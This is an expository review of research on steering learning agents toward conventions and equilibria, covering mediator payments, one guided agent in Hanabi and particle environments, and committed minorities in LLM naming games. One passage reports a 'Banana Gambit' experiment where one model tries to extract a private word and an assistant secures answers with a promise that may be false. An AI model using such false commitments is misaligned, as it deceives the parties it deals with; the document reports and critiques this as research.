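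In the stag hunt, a mediator could promise 3 to any hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. Hunting stag then earns 4 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting hare still earns 3, so each round of hare adds 1 to a hunter's regret. By Hartline's bound, two hunters that use exponential weights each hunt hare at most about 670 times in 10,000 rounds, so the mediator's payments average at most 0.40 per round. Over a million rounds, the same calculation gives an average of at most 0.04. The payments are small because the hunters soon hunt stag together, and the mediator then owes nothing.

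This is similar to the promised payments in the joint-or-alone game, where followers who could work out the consequences never collected a payment. Learners have to discover the consequences by experience, so the mediator pays for some of their mistakes. The mediator also needs a target that is an equilibrium without the payments. To keep the players of the Letchford-Conitzer game at (B, R), it would have to pay the row player at least 1 in every round, because T otherwise always earns that player one point more than B.

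## Experiments with one guided agent or a committed minority

A mediator who steers learners with payments has to be ready to pay all of them. Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a team of learning agents will coordinate if only one of them gets guidance. Other researchers have placed a few agents that never change their behaviour in a larger population and counted how many it takes to replace an established convention.

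### One agent with an additional goal

Liu and colleagues call their method Pre-Strategy Intervention. Every agent earns the team's reward for the task. One agent, which the experimenters pick by hand, also earns an extra reward for behaving in a particular way. That behavior must not conflict with the task, so the extra reward serves to select one of several good ways of doing the task.

The guided agent also has a "pre-policy module", a small neural network that takes the agent's observations and latest extra reward as input and passes its output to the rest of the agent's network. The module and the agent's policy train together, while the other agents learn the task as usual.

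The guided agent's policy keeps changing during training, partly in response to its teammates, so this isn't a Stackelberg commitment. The agent is closer to Schelling's delegate, who has a known reason to act in a certain way. How much this resembles a commitment depends on the size of the reward. In the example of the two logistics companies, giving one company a bonus of 1 for saving space would lower its threshold from 40% to 20%, but both companies choosing speed would still be an equilibrium. With a bonus above 2, that company would save space whatever the other did, and the other would then do so too.

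### Landmarks and card conventions

The simpler of the two test environments is a particle environment in which three agents move on a plane and try to cover three landmarks without colliding. The agents have to settle on one of six ways to assign themselves to the landmarks. In one version, the guided agent earns extra reward for being near a particular landmark. If it always goes there, its teammates still have to settle on one of the two remaining assignments. In another version, its target is the landmark whose nearest teammate is farthest away, so the target changes as the teammates move.

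The other environment is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. Players can give each other hints, but these are limited, and discarding a card earns one back. Good teams therefore rely on conventions about what a hint or a discard means. Liu and colleagues reward the guided player for following one of two:

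- "5 Save" protects the fives, since there is only one in each colour. The player loses 1 if its partner holds a five that nobody has hinted at and it gives a hint about something else.
- "The Chop" makes discards predictable. The player should discard its newest card without a hint. It loses 2 for discarding a different card, or 1 for discarding when all its cards have hints.

These penalties have a weight of only 0.02 to 0.035 in training. If the weight multiplies the penalty, breaking "5 Save" lowers the reward by at most 0.035 points, compared with the full point earned for playing a card. A penalty that small can hardly outweigh a real difference in how well two conventions work, but it could determine which one the agents learn if both work about equally well.

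The main comparisons separate the extra reward from the module:

| Method | Who gets the extra reward | Who gets the module |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided learning | nobody | nobody |
| Extra reward only | one agent | nobody |
| Pre-Strategy Intervention | one agent | the same agent |
| Global version | all agents | all agents |

Two existing methods, LIIR and LAIES, give every agent additional rewards meant only to help with the task. Liu and colleagues used only one of LAIES's two reward components, because the other requires access to all the agents' actions.

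### What the guided teams achieved

Liu and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and plotted average returns as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals. They did not include a table of final scores, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

Teams with one guided agent did better at the task than teams trained with LIIR or LAIES in both environments. The extra reward alone made the guided agent pursue its additional goal, but the team did better at the task when that agent also had the module. In two-player Hanabi, guiding both agents gave similar task performance to guiding one, but each guided agent followed the convention less closely on average. In four-player Hanabi, guiding one agent also produced higher scores than guiding all four.

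The guided teams, which used a separate network for each agent, generally beat unguided teams that also used separate networks, although the gap was less clear with one algorithm in the "Chop" experiment. Unguided teams whose agents shared one network often did about as well as the guided teams. Guidance therefore seems most useful when agents can't share a network, for instance because different companies own them.

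It also matters which agent is guided. In one particle experiment, one agent could move five times as fast as the other two. Guiding a slow agent worked slightly better than guiding the fast one, possibly because the two slow agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other.

In another set of tests, Liu and colleagues added noise to the players' beliefs about the cards in Hanabi, with "The Chop" as the convention:

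| When the noise was present | Noise level | Task performance | Following the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 0.2 | generally better than unguided teams | still effective |
| Training only | 0.05 | better than unguided teams | about the same as unguided agents with separate networks |
| Testing only | 0.02 | about the same as unguided agents that share a network | no clear advantage |

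Each test used a different noise level, so the tests don't isolate the effect of timing. Still, the advantage was weakest at the lowest noise level, which suggests that an unfamiliar kind of noise weakens it more than noise the agents have trained with.

Running more than five seeds would have been practical, at least in the particle environment. A particle run took about five minutes, so a hundred runs of one method would have taken a little over eight hours on one machine. A Hanabi run took about an hour.

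### Whether the teams reached an equilibrium

Liu and colleagues treat a high and stable return from the extra reward as strong evidence that the team has reached the preferred Nash equilibrium. But this return measures only what the guided agent does, so it doesn't show whether the partner has learned to correctly interpret the hints or discards. The better task scores do suggest that the partner has adapted in some way.

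The return is an imperfect measure even of the guided agent's behaviour. The "5 Save" penalty applies only to hints, so a player can earn a perfect return without ever protecting a five, by playing or discarding a card whenever its partner holds an unprotected one.

A direct test would be to freeze one agent, train the other further and check whether it improves, as Gerstgrasser and Parkes did with their followers. The experimenters could then remove the extra reward and see whether the convention persists. If it doesn't, the agents had reached an equilibrium of the game with the extra reward, which isn't necessarily an equilibrium of the original game.

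### The claim about independent learning

Liu and colleagues also use the experiments to support a claim about relevance graphs, which show when one agent's decision rule matters to another's. In an unguided team, each agent's best policy depends on the others', so the graph has a loop and independent learners may fail to match their policies. The graphs they draw for a team with one guided agent have no loop, so one could work out the agents' policies in order, starting with the guided agent's. They predict that this will make independent learning more workable.

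The results fit the prediction. In the particle environment, independent learners with one guided agent completed the task about as well as VDN, a method that trains the agents together on the team's reward. In Hanabi, guided independent learners did as well as or better than centrally trained ones.

However, guidance probably doesn't remove the loop. The guided agent still earns the task reward, which depends on its teammates' actions, so by Koller and Milch's test the teammates' rules are relevant to its own. In Hanabi, for example, how a partner should interpret a hint depends on when the guided player gives it, and whether the hint is worth giving depends on how the partner will interpret it. Fixing the guided player's policy would break this loop, but rewarding the player for following a convention doesn't.

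The comparison without the module also counts against the explanation. An agent with the extra reward but no module has the same teammates and payoffs, so it faces the same strategic dependencies, yet its team did worse at the task. The module must be helping for some other reason, such as its additional input or parameters.

A better test would compare the guided agent with an agent whose frozen policy follows the same convention. One could also train the agents in the order the graph implies, first the guided agent and then its teammates together, but Liu and colleagues leave this for future work.

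### Language models that announce a policy

Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar idea with language models. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller bargained over an object that cost the seller 40 units of a made-up currency. Without an intervention, they agreed on an average price of about 46. In the intervention, the buyer named a price, refused to change it and ignored counteroffers. Another model reviewed each negotiation and suggested raising or lowering the buyer's offer in the next one by 1 or 3. The buyer first offered 50, and the price fell to about 40 over five rounds of adjustment.

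This is much closer to a Stackelberg commitment. A seller that believes the offer is final should accept any price above 40. The commitment gains the buyer about 6 at the seller's expense and does not increase their combined payoff. Liu and colleagues describe the agreed price as a Nash equilibrium, but so is any other price that leaves both sides better off than no deal. The experiment shows that a firm offer can persuade a language model, at least when the model has no reason to hold out.

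In their other experiment, a model called the Banana Gambit answers questions while trying to get the user to say "banana", a stand-in for private information. An assistant can send it a message first, such as a promise to say the word if the answer is good. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 10:

| Topic | No message | Message written by a person | Message learned by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
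| Science | 1.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Cooking | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Fitness | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Pet care | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Average | 4.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The learned message made a large difference for science and fitness, where the model had been withholding its answer. It made no difference for cooking and almost none for pet care, where the model already gave a useful answer. The human-written message lowered the pet care score. Liu and colleagues report an average of 7.42 for the human-written message, but its four scores average 7.68, so the learned message trails it by more than they report.

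The evidence is thin. The published margins of error come from rating each fixed answer ten times, so they measure the rater's consistency, not how much the answers would vary. The promise is also a strange way to protect the user's information. If the user keeps it, the Gambit gets the word it was trying to obtain; otherwise, the improvement depends on a false commitment, which may not work on a model that has already been exposed to the trick.

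### How many it takes to change a convention

A leader who can't bind anyone may still be able to persuade some people to change their behaviour for a while. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour analysed this in 2009 as a public advertising campaign that recommends a good equilibrium. A random fraction α of the players follow the advice temporarily before acting in their own interest, as the other players do from the start.

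The effect depends on the game. When players share the cost of building a network, any fraction α above zero helps, and the guarantee improves as α grows. When players mainly want to match their neighbours, advertising achieves almost nothing if α is below one half, but slightly more than half is enough to get close to the best outcome. In some scheduling games, only full compliance gives a useful guarantee.

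In practice, a committed minority can change a group's convention. Most of the experiments use the naming game, in which randomly paired players each pick a name and score if the names match. Once everyone uses the same name, the experimenters introduce a minority that always uses another. In a 2018 experiment with people by Damon Centola and co-authors, the minority needed to be about 25% of the group.

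The minority can succeed with less than half because each agent remembers only a few encounters, and some agents will happen to meet several committed ones in a row. Suppose agents in a large population remember their last five partners and adopt the new name if at least m of them used it. If a fraction p of the population is committed, the probability x that a random partner uses the new name settles where

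x = p + (1 − p)F(x),

with F(x) the probability that at least m of five partners use it. When p is small, this equation has a solution with a low x, and the population gets stuck there. The tipping point is the value of p at which that solution disappears:

| Partners out of five who must use the new name | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 40% |

A slight preference for one name can therefore greatly affect how large a minority is needed to change the convention. If agents adopt the name they prefer after meeting it twice in five encounters, they will give it up only after meeting the other name at least four times in five. A minority of 3% could establish the preferred name, but a minority of 40% would be needed to replace it.

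### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the naming game with three Llama models and one Claude model. A typical group had 24 agents, ten possible names and a memory of five encounters. The prompt told each agent its past results and scores, but not that it belonged to a population. Groups settled on a shared name with each of the four models, and so did groups of up to 200 agents.

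Some names won much more often than others, even when agents with no memory had shown no preference between them. The bias appeared once the agents had a history. In one test with the names M and Q, an agent that had chosen M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next about 85% of the time. When the names were swapped throughout the history, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then introduced committed agents into groups that had already settled on one of two names. A large enough minority converted everyone else, while a smaller one left the group in a mixed state. The minority had to be larger to replace the name that groups tended to settle on without committed agents.

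*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, measured how large this difference can be, using four other models and every pair among eight names. In a population of DeepSeek agents, a minority of 3% could replace one name with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For another pair, the thresholds were closer, at 21% and 29%. In one case the population switched names without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could switch it back. The thresholds also varied with population size until the population was fairly large.

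These figures come from a more detailed version of the calculation above. This version tracks the share of agents with each possible memory, and Flint and colleagues checked it against simulations with the models themselves. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to more capable ones.

They also found that a committed group can sometimes do better by changing its target. To move a population from name A to name B, the group first promotes C, waits until everyone has adopted it, and then promotes B. This can require a smaller group than promoting B from the start, and it made one transition possible that no committed group could achieve directly. However, fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate name needed less total commitment than the direct route. In these tests, the population also could not return to a displaced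 name, because that name was no longer available at the next stage.

The group gains by preparing the followers with one policy and then switching to another, so this strategy isn't a fixed commitment. The leader that plays Top and then Bottom against a mean-based learner gains in the same way.

### Replications and doubts

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a replication in which six committed agents in a group of 24 replaced the established name after 162 interactions, or about 13 or 14 per agent. This 25% minority matches the human figure, but the evidence is limited to one run of one model, which the researchers chose because it converged.

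In the same benchmark, agents running any of five models matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Two agents that chose at random from ten names would match only a tenth of the time. These groups didn't develop a convention through interaction, since every agent started out choosing the first name. Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list for each agent in every interaction. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took 14 to 24 times as long to converge and did so in only two of three runs.

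Critics have also argued that the models might just be reproducing what they read about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the groups developed preferences that the individual agents didn't start with, and that small minorities could overturn conventions. These results make it unlikely that the models were just recalling a particular name, but they don't rule out that the models learned the general pattern of the game from their training data. The origin of the behaviour matters little for finding out whether a committed minority can move these particular agents, but it matters more for predicting what they would do in an unfamiliar setting or for drawing conclusions about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls such simulations an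 emerging but still unreliable method, and uses simpler agents whose rules are fully known.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) measures the tipping point more carefully. It runs 200 trials for each size of minority and defines the tipping point as the smallest share of committed agents that succeeds at least half the time. It tests both directions for every pair of names, and places the committed agents at the best-connected points of a network, at the worst-connected points, or at random.

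### One agent compared with a minority

The one guided agent in these experiments was a large part of the group, so it is comparable to a committed minority. It made up half the team in two-player Hanabi, a third in the particle environment and a quarter in four-player Hanabi. The one committed player in the joint-or-alone game is also a third of the group.

In a population of 24, a single committed agent accounts for about 4% of any other agent's encounters. While everyone else still uses the old name, the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners used the new name is less than 0.1%. With six committed agents, the chance is about 12%. One agent can still be enough if the population is already close to changing, as the thresholds of 3% or less show, but whether it is enough depends more on the two conventions than on the agent.

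Uncommitted agents can also have influence out of proportion to their numbers. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixes different language models in the same naming game and finds that the stronger model's convention takes over. It explains that models tend to repeat the most common name in their memory, and that larger models do so more consistently. The more consistent agents in a mixed population may therefore lead even if nobody chose them to.

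The experiments also differ in what the group gains. In Hanabi, a convention helps the team score, and guidance seems to have moved the teams to better outcomes. In the naming game, every name earns the same reward, so the agents are no better off once they have all switched to a new one. A minority that is too small to convert the rest lowers the group's success for as long as it persists. If three committed agents in a group of 24 fail to convert the others, the others match only about 87% of the time instead of always, and the committed agents match about 9%.
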